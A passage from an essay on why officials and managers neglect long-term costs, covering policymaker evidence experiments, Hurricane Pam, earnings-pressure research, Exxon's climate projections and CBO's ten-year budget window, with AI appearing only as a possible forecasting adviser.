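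The second experiment measured what governments did. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent came. When the researchers phoned town halls 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of control towns were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, although the true effect could be from about zero to 20 points. For every 100 mayors invited, about four towns adopted reminders because of the session.

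Tax reminder letters are an easy case. They cost little, offend few people and bring in money while the mayor is still in office, whereas a sea wall costs a lot now and may not be needed for 20 years. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that recommending the letters without any evidence would have worked as well. Mayors who couldn't run again were as likely to attend as the others and not much less likely to adopt the letters, so the short-term goal of re-election was probably not mayors' only motive.

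### Making long-term benefits legible

Many decisions are harder to judge than whether to send a reminder letter. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US federal employees for the highest cost at which they would support funding each of six hypothetical programs. The programs differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and whether they changed the final outcome or only a step toward it. These officials valued a program with 10 percent more impact only about 3 percent more, an elasticity of 0.33.

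If that elasticity applies to duration, a program whose benefits last ten years would seem only about 2.1 times (10^0.33) as valuable as one whose benefits last one year. An official who values programs this way will neglect the long term even without being impatient.

Toma and Bell then tried two aids. Showing two similar programs side by side raised the elasticity to 0.59, at which the ten-year program would seem worth about 3.9 times as much. A calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected raised it to 0.53. Officials may have good reasons for not valuing programs in proportion to their impact, but doing the division for them wouldn't weaken those reasons. So at least part of the problem was that the impact was hard to grasp, and an AI adviser could easily provide both aids for every decision. The evidence is limited to 192 employees, according to the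 Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, and none of them had to find money for the programs.

Making benefits easier to see could also make exaggerated benefits more persuasive. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 American local officials to choose between hypothetical programs. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with none. But they were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend one tested in a randomized experiment than one tested in a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also thought studies with large effects were more rigorous, even when the studies were otherwise the same. In the earlier sea wall example, supporters who published the highest of 20 estimates might therefore persuade officials because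 the figure was so high.

The same officials were 6 points more likely to recommend a program if its results had improved after two years than if the summary left out long-term results. This difference isn't directly comparable with the 28-point gap, which is between a large effect and no effect. Officials were 8.9 points more likely to recommend a program when the politics were favorable, such as when the council was supportive, than when they were unfavorable. Only 0.7 percent of the people invited took part, so these officials may be more interested in evidence than most.

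Officials also have to judge how far to trust a forecast. In the usual statistical model,

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (forecast − old estimate),

where *k* is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of the two variances. Suppose an official thinks the $10 million sea wall would prevent $9 million of damage, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and an AI forecasts $12 million. If the forecast is as precise as her own estimate, *k* is 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5, so she should raise her estimate to $10.5 million and build the wall. If the forecast's standard deviation is $4 million, *k* is 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2, and she should stop at $9.6 million and not build. An official who pays no attention to precision might use a *k* of 0.3 both times. She would arrive at $9.9 million and turn down the wall even when the forecast was good enough to justify it.

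Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that people at development-bank workshops paid too little attention to how precise results were. Participants also gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. Together the two biases could make them expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than they should, and be too sure of it. Researchers at the workshops had much the same biases as officials. Hjort and colleagues also found that people pay too little attention to precision, but they looked for the bias toward good news and didn't find it, so the evidence on that bias is mixed.

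Participants did better when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. An AI adviser's forecast of flood damage has no sample size, so the adviser would need another plain way to show how reliable the forecast is, such as its own record on similar questions.

### Cities that ignored their own results

Cities ought to find it easiest to act on experiments they ran themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities. Most tested whether a new or reworded letter or email would get more people to do something, such as pay a fine. The cities had helped design the new versions, which were cheap and had already cleared any political obstacles. Two to six years later, cities were using the new version in 27 percent of cases.

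That figure includes versions that failed, which a city was right to drop. But the results made surprisingly little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 30 percent of the versions that clearly worked and 25 percent of those that seemed to make things worse. They adopted versions with larger effects somewhat more often, though chance could explain the difference.

Whether the city had been sending a letter before the trial mattered far more. Cities that had been sending one kept the new wording in 14 of 21 cases. When the trial introduced a new letter, the city kept sending it in only 6 of 52 cases. The gap was 55 percentage points, while researchers and staff of such units had expected 11. The cost of paper doesn't explain this, because the pattern was similar for online messages. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to inertia. Somebody already has the job of sending an existing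 letter, and changing the words is easy, but a new letter needs a new routine, and usually nobody set one up after the trial.

When asked what would help them adopt successful changes, city employees ranked more priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities improved the outcomes they were targeting by an average of 0.89 percentage points, instead of the 2.7 points they would have gained by adopting every version that worked.

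This suggests that better forecasts may not be enough. An AI that only made forecasts would give these employees more information, which was what they needed least. One that also drafted the letter, compiled the mailing list and scheduled the mailing would reduce some of the inertia, much as an AI that fills in pension forms might help a saver. The Brazilian experiment may have worked partly for the same reason. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed its data and estimated that the evidence had a larger effect in towns that were already sending some kind of letter.

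### How much weight people give to advice

Even people who ask for advice tend to give it too little weight. In 2000 Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published experiments in which people estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimates and then revised their own. Participants stayed closer to their first guesses than they should have. Yaniv and Kleinberger attributed this to people knowing the reasons behind their own opinions but seeing only the adviser's conclusions. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

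If this account is right, it ought to help that an AI can give its reasons at any length. But in the South Korean pension experiment, adding a short explanation to the AI's advice made no detectable difference.

Evidence is mixed on whether people trust machines less than humans. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that ordinary people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals gave such advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

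Part of the conflict may come from whom researchers ask. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who have to decide whether to follow it. Officials do both at different times. They may admire an AI's report in a meeting and later have to decide whether to follow it when they approve the budget.

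There is still little evidence on how officials respond to AI advice. In a recent experiment, 813 Italian policymakers chose between research summaries that differed in cost, speed and authorship. They strongly disliked summaries produced entirely by AI, even after accounting for the savings in money and time, but preferred AI summaries reviewed by experts to those written by experts alone. In Dutch experiments, neither citizens nor civil servants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human expert's. Citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

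Officials' stated preferences may differ from what they do in practice. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* cites a Lithuanian study with evidence that ministers already use chatbots to structure their ideas. A minister who would reject an official report written by an AI may still ask a chatbot what to think about a report written by humans.

### Hurricane Pam

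The experiments mostly concern small or hypothetical programs, but the planning for a hurricane in New Orleans shows how officials responded to a forecast of catastrophe. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, traces the planning back to 1998, when Hurricane Georges headed for Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. State and federal planners worked out what would have happened if it hadn't, and in August 2000 Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan, but FEMA didn't respond.

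A new FEMA director visited in 2001, was surprised that no federal plan existed and promised to support one. That fall, a contractor began gathering information for $97,000, but the work kept stopping because of budget problems, disagreements over its scope and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security. A 2002 study found that about 100,000 people in the area had no transportation.

Enough money to start on the plan finally came through in March 2004, and Louisiana had to spend it by the end of September. With so little time, the planners invented a hurricane, Pam, and asked officials to write the plan while responding to the imaginary storm. FEMA thought the first proposal was too expensive, so the state cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses later said other studies and plans already covered evacuation.

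In July 2004 more than 300 officials spent eight days on a scenario in which Pam, a slow Category 3 hurricane, put 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans, drove more than a million people from their homes and killed more than 60,000. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) announced "great progress" and quoted a Louisiana official who promised to polish the plans over the next 60 days. A follow-up session planned for September was delayed because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel, and Louisiana didn't pay for it either, although it could have.

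FEMA's head of response at the time, Eric Tolbert, later told Senate investigators that he had been under no pressure to continue, since he had no money. He thought the turning point came when FEMA's next director, Michael Brown, returned from Asia after the tsunami of December 2004. Tolbert told him that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people. The forecast hadn't changed, but Brown, who had just seen the aftermath of a similar disaster, backed more planning.

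At a workshop in late July 2005, officials agreed that they should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before a storm arrived. They also reported that transportation planning was less than 10 percent done, and the city said it didn't have enough qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the buses. Katrina struck on August 29, two days after FEMA received a draft transportation plan. Thomas (2005), testifying for the contractor that ran the workshops, called the whole plan "version 1.0" and said it needed to be version 10.0.

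Officials did use parts of the plan. Rescuers took people by boat and helicopter to the nearest high ground and came back for more, as the workshops had proposed, and medical teams set up the large triage centers in the plan. But the next step was to move people on by road. Without transportation, many of those rescued waited on dry ground for days without food or water.

### Whether the warning saved lives

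Katrina killed more than 1,500 people, according to the Senate report's summary, *Hurricane Katrina*. In *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), Madhu Beriwal, the head of the planning contractor, argues that Pam helped keep the number of deaths below what it had forecast. Pam's scenario assumed that 36 percent of people would leave before the storm, but more than 80 percent left before Katrina, after the city ordered its first mandatory evacuation. Beriwal mostly credits accurate weather forecasts and news coverage, but thinks Pam's forecast of mass deaths also influenced officials.

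The evacuation can't explain the whole gap. Pam's forecast was 61,290 deaths among 1.9 million residents and visitors. If 36 percent left, about 1.2 million stayed, and the forecast deaths were about 5 percent of them. If 80 to 90 percent had left and 5 percent of the rest had died, the toll would have been between about 9,500 and 19,000. Beriwal reported about 1,100 deaths in Louisiana and more than 3,000 people still missing. Even if all the missing had died, the toll there would have been far lower. Katrina moved faster than the imaginary storm, which may explain some of the difference, and the forecast may also have been too high.

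This makes it hard to judge a warning by its outcome, because if officials act on a forecast and prevent the deaths, the forecast looks exaggerated. Beriwal's company had an interest in crediting the exercise, but Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that state and local officials also said ideas from Pam had reduced the harm.

### Warnings that nobody remembers

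Five months after Hurricane Katrina, a U.S. senator called it a "predicted, known, and trackable event," according to *Senate Hearing 109-403*. FEMA's announcement shows that officials had the prediction a year in advance. But people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how obvious it was beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than others did, and believed they would have expected it.

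Pam was also one of many exercises that needed officials' attention in 2004. PBS (2006) reports that only two of the more than 200 homeland security exercises that year were about preparing for hurricanes. If terrorists had carried out an attack like one in the other exercises, investigators would have asked why officials ignored that exercise.

Stories about ignored warnings are also a biased sample. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true. They act on 50, preventing any disaster, and ignore the other 50. On average, five of the ignored warnings come true. A historian who studies those five disasters will find an ignored warning behind each and may conclude that officials never listen, although they listened half the time. Few people will write about the five disasters that officials prevented or the 90 false alarms.

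Ignoring a warning can be the right decision. If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost $8 million, the expected loss is $800,000, which is less than the $1 million it would cost to prepare. Officials who received 50 such warnings would be right to ignore them all, even though about five would come true.

FEMA's failure to pay for the September session looks like a mistake even without hindsight. Suppose there was only a 1 percent chance of such a storm before the next session, and the planning would have saved ten lives if it came. Then the $15,000 would have saved 0.1 lives on average, or one life per $150,000, and US agencies often accept costs of millions of dollars for each life saved. The assumption that planning would have saved ten lives is the weak point, because officials at the July 2005 workshop identified the need for buses and still didn't get them.

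A fairer test of whether officials listen would start with a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which would come true. DellaVigna and colleagues did something similar by following every trial the unit had run, including the failures. If governments kept a dated record of their AI advisers' forecasts and what officials did about each, researchers could do the same for warnings.

The record would also protect a good adviser. An AI that correctly gives each of many floods a 10 percent chance will seem to have raised a false alarm about nine times out of ten. If Yaniv and Kleinberger are right about reputations, officials may stop listening before the tenth warning. The full record would let them see that about one in ten of these warnings had come true.

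## Earnings pressure and managers who sacrifice long-term value

The water company executive who foresaw that cutting staff would lead to big failures may not have been unusual. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed finance executives at 401 companies and found that most would knowingly give up some of their company's long-term value to make its earnings look better. Such executives would learn little from a forecast of the damage.

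### What finance executives said

Seventy-eight percent of the executives said they would sacrifice value to make earnings smoother from one quarter to the next. To meet an earnings target, 55 percent would delay a new project even if the company lost a little value, and 80 percent would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. The plant manager does much the same when she puts off work on her pumps.

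Executives in the survey also considered a project that would return 16 percent a year at a company whose capital costs 12 percent, so it was worth doing. Starting it would reduce that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. If the company would still exactly meet analysts' forecast, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent on average. If the project would make the company miss the forecast by 10 cents, the average fell to 59 percent, and only 18 percent of executives were certain that their company would go ahead.

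The average fell again, to 52 percent, when the company was going to miss by 50 cents even without the project. If executives cared only about meeting the forecast, they should have been more willing to start the project once they were going to miss it anyway. They may worry about every cent of earnings, or think a company in trouble should save its cash.

More executives agreed that meeting earnings targets helped management's outside reputation (77 percent) than agreed that helping employees earn bonuses was a reason to meet them (40 percent). One said in an interview, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Several explained that investors expect any well-run company to be able to find an extra cent or two of earnings, so they suspect hidden problems at one that misses its target. A board that rewrote the plant manager's bonus might therefore remove only part of the pressure on her.

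In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) describe asking finance chiefs about a more honest approach, in which a company that had just missed its target would tell investors that it could have met the target through several legal maneuvers but had chosen not to. None of the finance chiefs thought this was credible.

The survey dates from 2003, and the 2006 article cites evidence that companies had since become less likely to exactly meet or narrowly beat forecasts. Only about one in ten of the people invited responded, and they described what they would do, which may differ from what they have done. But executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to destroy value.

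It is less clear that the stock market is to blame. Among the private companies that responded, 86 percent would cut discretionary spending to meet a target and 59 percent would delay a project, slightly higher shares than among public companies. Private companies have no public share price to protect, but many said meeting earnings targets helped them keep to the terms of their loans.

### Why managers inflate earnings that fool nobody

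*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers who care about the share price will keep inflating earnings even when investors see through the practice perfectly. Some economists had doubted that a well-informed stock market could cause this behavior, reasoning that managers would gain nothing by inflating earnings if investors weren't fooled.

Suppose the chemical firm's chief executive can raise this year's earnings by putting off useful work, which will cost the firm more next year. The firm pays out all its earnings to shareholders, who require a return of 10 percent a year. She expects to sell a fifth of her shares this year and keep the rest. Investors see the firm's earnings but not how much work she has put off.

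Investors use this year's earnings to predict later ones. Some of any increase is luck, and in this example they expect a tenth of it to last. If earnings are a dollar higher than expected, investors expect an extra 10 cents every year from then on. At a 10 percent return, this adds $1 to the firm's market value.

The arithmetic is simplest if the chief executive begins the year owning the whole firm. If she borrows one more dollar from next year's earnings, she receives the dollar and sells a fifth of her shares for 20 cents more, a gain of $1.20. Next year she bears only four fifths of the resulting loss, because the buyers of her shares bear the rest. A loss of $1.65 next year is equivalent to one of $1.50 today, and four fifths of that is $1.20. She will therefore give up as much as $1.65 of next year's earnings for an extra dollar now, as if the firm were borrowing at 65 percent interest.

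Stein's general result is

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − π)] × [1 + (π*α*₀ ÷ *r*)],

where *b* is the amount she borrows and *c*′(*b*) is next year's bill for the last dollar of it. The return that shareholders require is *r*, the fraction of her shares that she sells is π, and *α*₀ is the fraction of a surprise in earnings that investors expect to last. With the numbers above, *c*′(*b*) is (1.1 ÷ 0.8) × (1 + 0.2) = 1.65.

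She puts off the least valuable work first, so every extra dollar she borrows costs more than the one before. Suppose borrowing *b* million dollars leads to a bill of 1.1*b* + 0.1375*b*² million dollars. If she borrows $2 million, the bill is $2.75 million and the last dollar costs $1.65.

If the business would earn $10 million a year without the borrowing, she reports $10 million, plus the $2 million she borrows, minus the $2.75 million bill for last year's borrowing, or $9.25 million. Investors understand her motives, so they add back $750,000 and correctly conclude that the underlying business earns $10 million. The borrowing costs the firm $750,000 a year and doesn't mislead investors.

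But if she stops for a year, she reports only $7.25 million. Investors again add $750,000 and conclude that the business earned $8 million. They expect a tenth of the $2 million shortfall to last, so they reduce their valuation of the firm by $2 million. Yet stopping makes the firm more valuable, because she gives up $2 million this year to avoid a $2.75 million bill next year.

Announcing that she has stopped borrowing for good would not convince investors. If they believed her, borrowing another dollar would still gain her $1.20, so she would want to start again, and investors know this. Stein compares her position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. The finance chiefs who thought investors would never believe such an announcement seem to have understood this problem.

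### What a better forecast would change

The chief executive in the model already knows how large next year's bill will be, so hearing the figure again from her AI adviser gives her no reason to behave differently. A forecast would help only if she had been underestimating the bill, and even then she would accept a bill of up to $1.65 for each dollar.

Suppose investors also have AI forecasters, which predict the firm's underlying business so well that this year's earnings add nothing to what they know. An extra dollar of earnings no longer raises the share price, so *α*₀ is zero. The manager has less reason to put off work, but she still has some, because she sells a fifth of her shares before next year's bill arrives, and the buyers can't see how much work she has put off. She now accepts a bill of up to about $1.38 for each dollar she borrows, and she borrows $1 million instead of $2 million.

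If investors can also verify what work she has put off, they lower the share price by the present value of the bill. She then bears the whole bill, four fifths through the shares she keeps and one fifth through the lower price of those she sells, so she gains from putting off work only if the firm gains too.

| Who has the forecast | Largest bill she accepts for $1 now | Amount borrowed each year | Bill the next year |
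|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chief executive | $1.65 | $2 million | $2.75 million |
| Investors too | $1.38 | $1 million | $1.24 million |
| Investors too, who can also verify her actions | $1.10 | $0 | $0 |

Verification works only if investors can interpret what they verify. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) points out that managers may underinvest even when investors can see exactly how much the firm invests, if investors don't know how much it should invest. A $2 million cut in the maintenance budget could reflect neglect or a cheaper way to look after the firm's pumps. To tell which, investors would need a forecast of the pumps' condition as well as the budget.

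An AI might even make matters worse if it gave investors a complete list of a firm's long-term expenses but no good estimate of what they would bring in, because managers might then cut more of them. Stein describes Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that financed small technology companies through a subsidiary. Until accounting standards changed in 1985, those companies' losses didn't appear in Analog's reported profits. After the change they did, and Analog's yearly investment in such companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its spending on in-house research continued to grow. This is only one company, and Stein calls the case suggestive.

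AI could make verification much easier. It could compare a plant's inspection records, sensor readings and repair orders with its budget, and report any work the plant had put off. At present even the company's board may not know about such delays. Graham and colleagues note that boards usually see the projects management wants to approve and not the valuable ones it has rejected, and recommend that boards ask which large projects management turned down and why. A board's AI could ask this about every project, if managers had to give it the records. The internal prediction markets described earlier suggest that some managers would resist.

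Even full verification might not be enough outside Stein's model, which assumes that investors are rational. Stein cites other work in which irrational traders move share prices and managers who will soon sell their shares avoid long-term investments, even though everyone has perfect information.

### Whether listed companies invest too little

Managers may sacrifice long-term value without doing much damage to the economy. To measure the damage, researchers need to know how companies would invest without pressure from the stock market. Several have compared public companies with private ones to find out.

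Asker and colleagues compared public and private American firms using more than 400,000 firm-years of data from 2001 to 2011. Among firms of similar size in the same industry and with similar opportunities, the private ones invested substantially more. Private firms also changed their investment about four times as much as public ones did when opportunities improved or worsened. The gap was larger where earnings news had a greater effect on share prices, and it disappeared where earnings news had no effect. Stein's model predicts this pattern, and laziness among managers of public companies explains it less well.

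*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) found almost the opposite in tax returns from a representative sample of US corporations. Public and private firms invested similar amounts in physical capital, but public firms invested about 50 percent more in research and development, relative to their assets, than comparable private firms. An earlier version of the work, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), also followed firms that changed status and found that they put a larger share of their investment into research after joining the stock market and a smaller share after leaving it.

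The two studies conflict over whether public firms invest less, but both show signs of earnings pressure. In the tax data, public firms invested more in research than private firms, and the gap shrank but didn't disappear when shareholders put more pressure on earnings. A stock market listing may help a firm raise money for research while also giving its managers a reason to spend less of that money than they should. If so, a firm could benefit from being public and benefit more if its investors could verify what managers cut.

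Firms can also change the kind of research they do without changing how much they spend on it. Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, found that public firms' patents relied more on existing knowledge than private firms' patents did, and were less likely to be in new areas of technology. Their evidence suggests that the shorter investment horizon of public markets is an important reason.

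Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short‐Term Oriented?*, observes that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for at least 40 years. If the critics were right, the long-term costs should have appeared by now, yet corporate profitability hasn't declined. *Don’t Blame Stock Markets for Peril of Short-Termism* (2018) points out that capital spending has also fallen in countries that depend less on stock markets, and suggests other causes, such as better information technology and the movement of basic manufacturing to China.

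Kaplan's argument is strong against the claim that short-termism is steadily ruining American business, but weaker against Stein. In the example above, the chemical firm's profits are $750,000 lower every year than they could be, but they never decline, so someone who looked only at the trend would see nothing wrong. Profits can also rise for reasons unrelated to good long-term decisions, such as weaker competition.

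Share prices are also hard to interpret. Sampson and Shi (2018), in *Are US firms and markets becoming more short-term oriented?*, found that investors discounted American firms more and more heavily between 1980 and 2013, which suggests growing impatience. Defenders of the market have replied to such worries by noting that a company's shares usually rise when it announces new investment, but Stein's model shows why this is a weak defense. If investors know that the chief executive only accepts projects that return more than 65 percent, they should be delighted when she finds one, and they will never hear about the projects returning 30 percent that she turned down.

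On balance, the evidence suggests that many managers give up some long-term value under earnings pressure, but nobody has shown that the total loss is large.

### The AI building boom

In 2026, large public technology companies are spending enormous sums on data centers that may take years to pay for themselves, and investors have continued to finance them. This is good evidence against the idea that stock market investors never wait for distant profits.

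It is weaker evidence against Stein's model, which concerns investments that outsiders can't easily see. Stein argues that earnings pressure is least likely to reduce spending on plant and equipment, because that spending is easy to identify in a company's accounts. Accounting rules also spread the cost over time. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center that it expects to last ten years, it typically deducts about $1 billion a year from its earnings. If it spent the $10 billion on maintenance or staff training, it would usually have to deduct it all at once. A company could therefore build data centers on a huge scale and still put off repairs to meet a quarterly target.

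The boom in AI spending could be a form of short-termism. If investors are rewarding companies for spending on AI, a manager who cares about this year's share price has a reason to build more than the company needs. The amount of spending alone doesn't show whether managers are being patient or following the market.

### Exxon's accurate forecasts

Exxon is perhaps the best-known example of a company that had an accurate long-range forecast and didn't act on it. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined every projection they could find in the company's documents and its scientists' papers from 1977 to 2003 (*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, 2023). There were 16, and on average they predicted warming of 0.2°C per decade. Depending on the method, between 63 and 83 percent were consistent with the temperatures that followed.

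Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is perfect and zero is no better than predicting no warming. The projections averaged 67 percent. Predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. A projection in a briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers in 1982 scored 82 percent. But in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists didn't yet understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions.

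Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, and only some of Exxon's internal documents are public. Still, anyone can compare the published projections with later temperatures. Because the researchers scored all the projections they found, including the poor ones, their results are better evidence of foresight than a single warning picked out afterwards.

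It isn't clear evidence of short-termism, however, because most of the damage falls on other people, as with Roe's motorists. Suppose a company earns $10 from a barrel of oil that eventually does $40 of damage to the climate, and its shareholders bear 10 cents of that damage. Even with perfect foresight and unlimited patience, the company would gain $9.90 by selling the barrel.

The chemical company DuPont offers clearer evidence of this kind of calculation. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines six decades of DuPont's emissions of PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. An abstract of the paper reports that, judging by internal documents disclosed in trials, polluting was the best choice for shareholders even if the company anticipated its legal liability. The main reason was the long delay before it would have to pay. For example, at a discount rate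 of 10 percent, a $100 million fine in 30 years is equivalent to about $5.7 million today, so a company would rather risk the fine than spend $20 million to prevent the pollution.

At a discount rate of 2 percent, the same fine would have a present value of about $55 million, and the company would prevent the pollution. Impatience and harm to others can therefore be hard to separate. But a company that discounts a fine at the same rate as its other costs isn't making a mistake by its own standard.

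Some of Exxon's behavior may still have been short-termist. Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies over climate change, and governments may yet make some oil reserves too costly to use. If those losses exceed what the company gained by delay, its managers will have failed their shareholders as well as everyone else. A forecast of legal and political risks might have influenced them more than a forecast of temperature, though they might equally have responded by preparing a stronger legal defense.

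## Congressional budget scoring and the ten-year window

The US Congress already has an adviser much like the one that optimists hope AI will provide. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that forecasts what bills will cost but makes no recommendations. Its estimates usually stop after ten years, and legislators have become skilled at moving costs outside them. But the estimates have also helped stop or shrink some expensive bills.

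### An adviser inside the legislature

Congress created CBO because it wanted figures that didn't come from the president. *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* (Joyce, 2024) describes how Richard Nixon would sign spending bills and then refuse to spend the money on programs he opposed. Congress had no process for considering the budget as a whole, so the president's version was the only one. A 1974 act restricted such refusals, gave each chamber a budget committee and established CBO, which opened the next year. Joyce thinks CBO has become more influential than even its most optimistic founders might have expected, and that its figures tend to keep presidents' budgets more honest.

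People in Washington call a bill's predicted effect on the deficit its score. To calculate it, CBO starts from a baseline, which is its projection of future deficits if current laws broadly stay as they are. If *Bₜ* is the baseline deficit in year *t* and *Dₜ* is the deficit with the bill in force, the score over a ten-year budget window is

(*D₁* − *B₁*) + (*D₂* − *B₂*) + … + (*D₁₀* − *B₁₀*).

For tax bills, CBO uses estimates from the Joint Committee on Taxation. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, analysts account for how people will respond to a bill, such as how many more will claim a benefit, but usually leave out its effects on the whole economy. They also score each bill as written, without predicting how a later Congress might change it.

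The formula has no discount rate, so a dollar in year 10 counts as much as a dollar in year 1. A dollar in year 11 doesn't count at all. Legislators who cared only about the score would therefore give equal weight to budget effects anywhere in the ten years and ignore any that came later.

A Senate rule partly makes up for this. Most controversial bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but budget bills can pass by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. In 1985, after Senator Robert Byrd complained that one such bill contained 122 extraneous items, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to adopt his rule against them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) lists the rule's six tests, one of which excludes any provision that would increase the deficit in a year beyond the window. If a senator objects to a provision on these grounds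 and the presiding officer agrees, the provision comes out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

The Byrd rule gives budget forecasts unusual power because a majority with fewer than 60 votes can't ignore them. Sponsors who want a permanent tax cut have to find savings for the years after the window or let the cut expire.

### How accurate CBO has been

CBO regularly compares its projections with what happened. In a 2019 review, it found that its deficit projections were off by an average of 1 percent of GDP for the coming fiscal year and 2 percent for the fiscal year four years after that. The overestimates and underestimates nearly canceled out, so there was little sign of bias. A later review by CBO (2024), covering projections from 1984 to 2023, found that they had tended to overestimate deficits. CBO's short-range errors were about as large as the White House's, so its advantage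 lies more in its independence than in greater skill.

CBO's deficit projections for a single year can be far off. The 2023 deficit was $1.0 trillion, or 3.9 percent of GDP, larger than CBO had projected. The fiscal 2025 deficit was $214 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP, smaller than projected (CBO 2026). More than half of the 2025 difference came from tariffs. CBO has to assume that policies stay as they are unless the government has officially announced a change, so it projected $76 billion in customs duties. After President Trump raised tariffs, the government collected $195 billion.

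These reviews don't measure the accuracy of individual bill scores. Before comparing a projection with the outcome, CBO adjusts it for laws passed in the meantime, using its own estimates of what those laws cost. Any error in a score therefore becomes part of the total error, and nobody can separate it from the rest. CBO estimates that the 2025 tax law will cost an average of about $340 billion a year, which is roughly 1 percent of GDP, or half the usual error in a deficit projection five years ahead. If the 2030 deficit is larger than expected, economists won't be able to tell from that alone whether the score was wrong.

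### Ways around the window

Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year. If it is permanent, it scores at $1 trillion over ten years. If it is written to expire after five years, it scores at $500 billion, but it will still cost $1 trillion over the decade if a later Congress renews it.

Congress gave the 2001 tax cut an expiry date to satisfy the Byrd rule. Some senators defended the date as a chance to reconsider the law once the economy had changed, which is a reasonable ground for making a law temporary. But the date also had the odd result that the law, as written, abolished the estate tax only for people who died in 2010. Congress later extended most of the tax cuts and then made them permanent. The 2017 tax law also cut corporate taxes permanently but set most of its cuts for individuals to expire after 2025.

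Sponsors can also pull revenue into the window from later years. A 2006 law extended tax cuts on capital gains and dividends, which would have increased deficits after the law's five-year window. Its sponsors offset this with provisions that raised money in those later years, rather than with an expiry date. The official estimate put the law's cost about $900 million lower over ten years than over five.

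One of those provisions let more high earners move their savings into Roth retirement accounts, which are taxed when people put money in instead of when they withdraw it. Suppose a saver moves $100,000 and pays 25 percent tax, so the government collects $25,000 today. If she had left the money in her old account and it had doubled in 20 years, the government would have collected $50,000 when she withdrew it. At a 3.5 percent interest rate, the two payments are worth about the same today, so the government gains nothing. But the bill's score improves by $25,000, because the lost $50,000 falls outside the ten-year window.

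Another method is to start the costs late. A benefit of $100 billion a year that begins in year 6 scores at $500 billion, although it will cost $1 trillion in every decade after the first. The CLASS program, a voluntary long-term care insurance plan in the 2010 health care law, combined late costs with early revenue by requiring members to pay premiums for five years before they could claim benefits. CBO estimated that it would reduce deficits by about $70 billion through 2019, but warned that it would eventually increase them.

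In each case the forecast was public and CBO disclosed the later costs. The problem arose because Congress had given the ten-year figure special status, which made it a proxy for a bill's true cost.

### Two baselines for the 2025 tax law

By 2025 the expiry dates in the 2017 tax law had become a problem for the Republicans who wrote them. CBO's baseline assumed that taxes would rise on schedule, so CBO would score an extension of the tax cuts as costing trillions of dollars, and making them permanent would break the Byrd rule.

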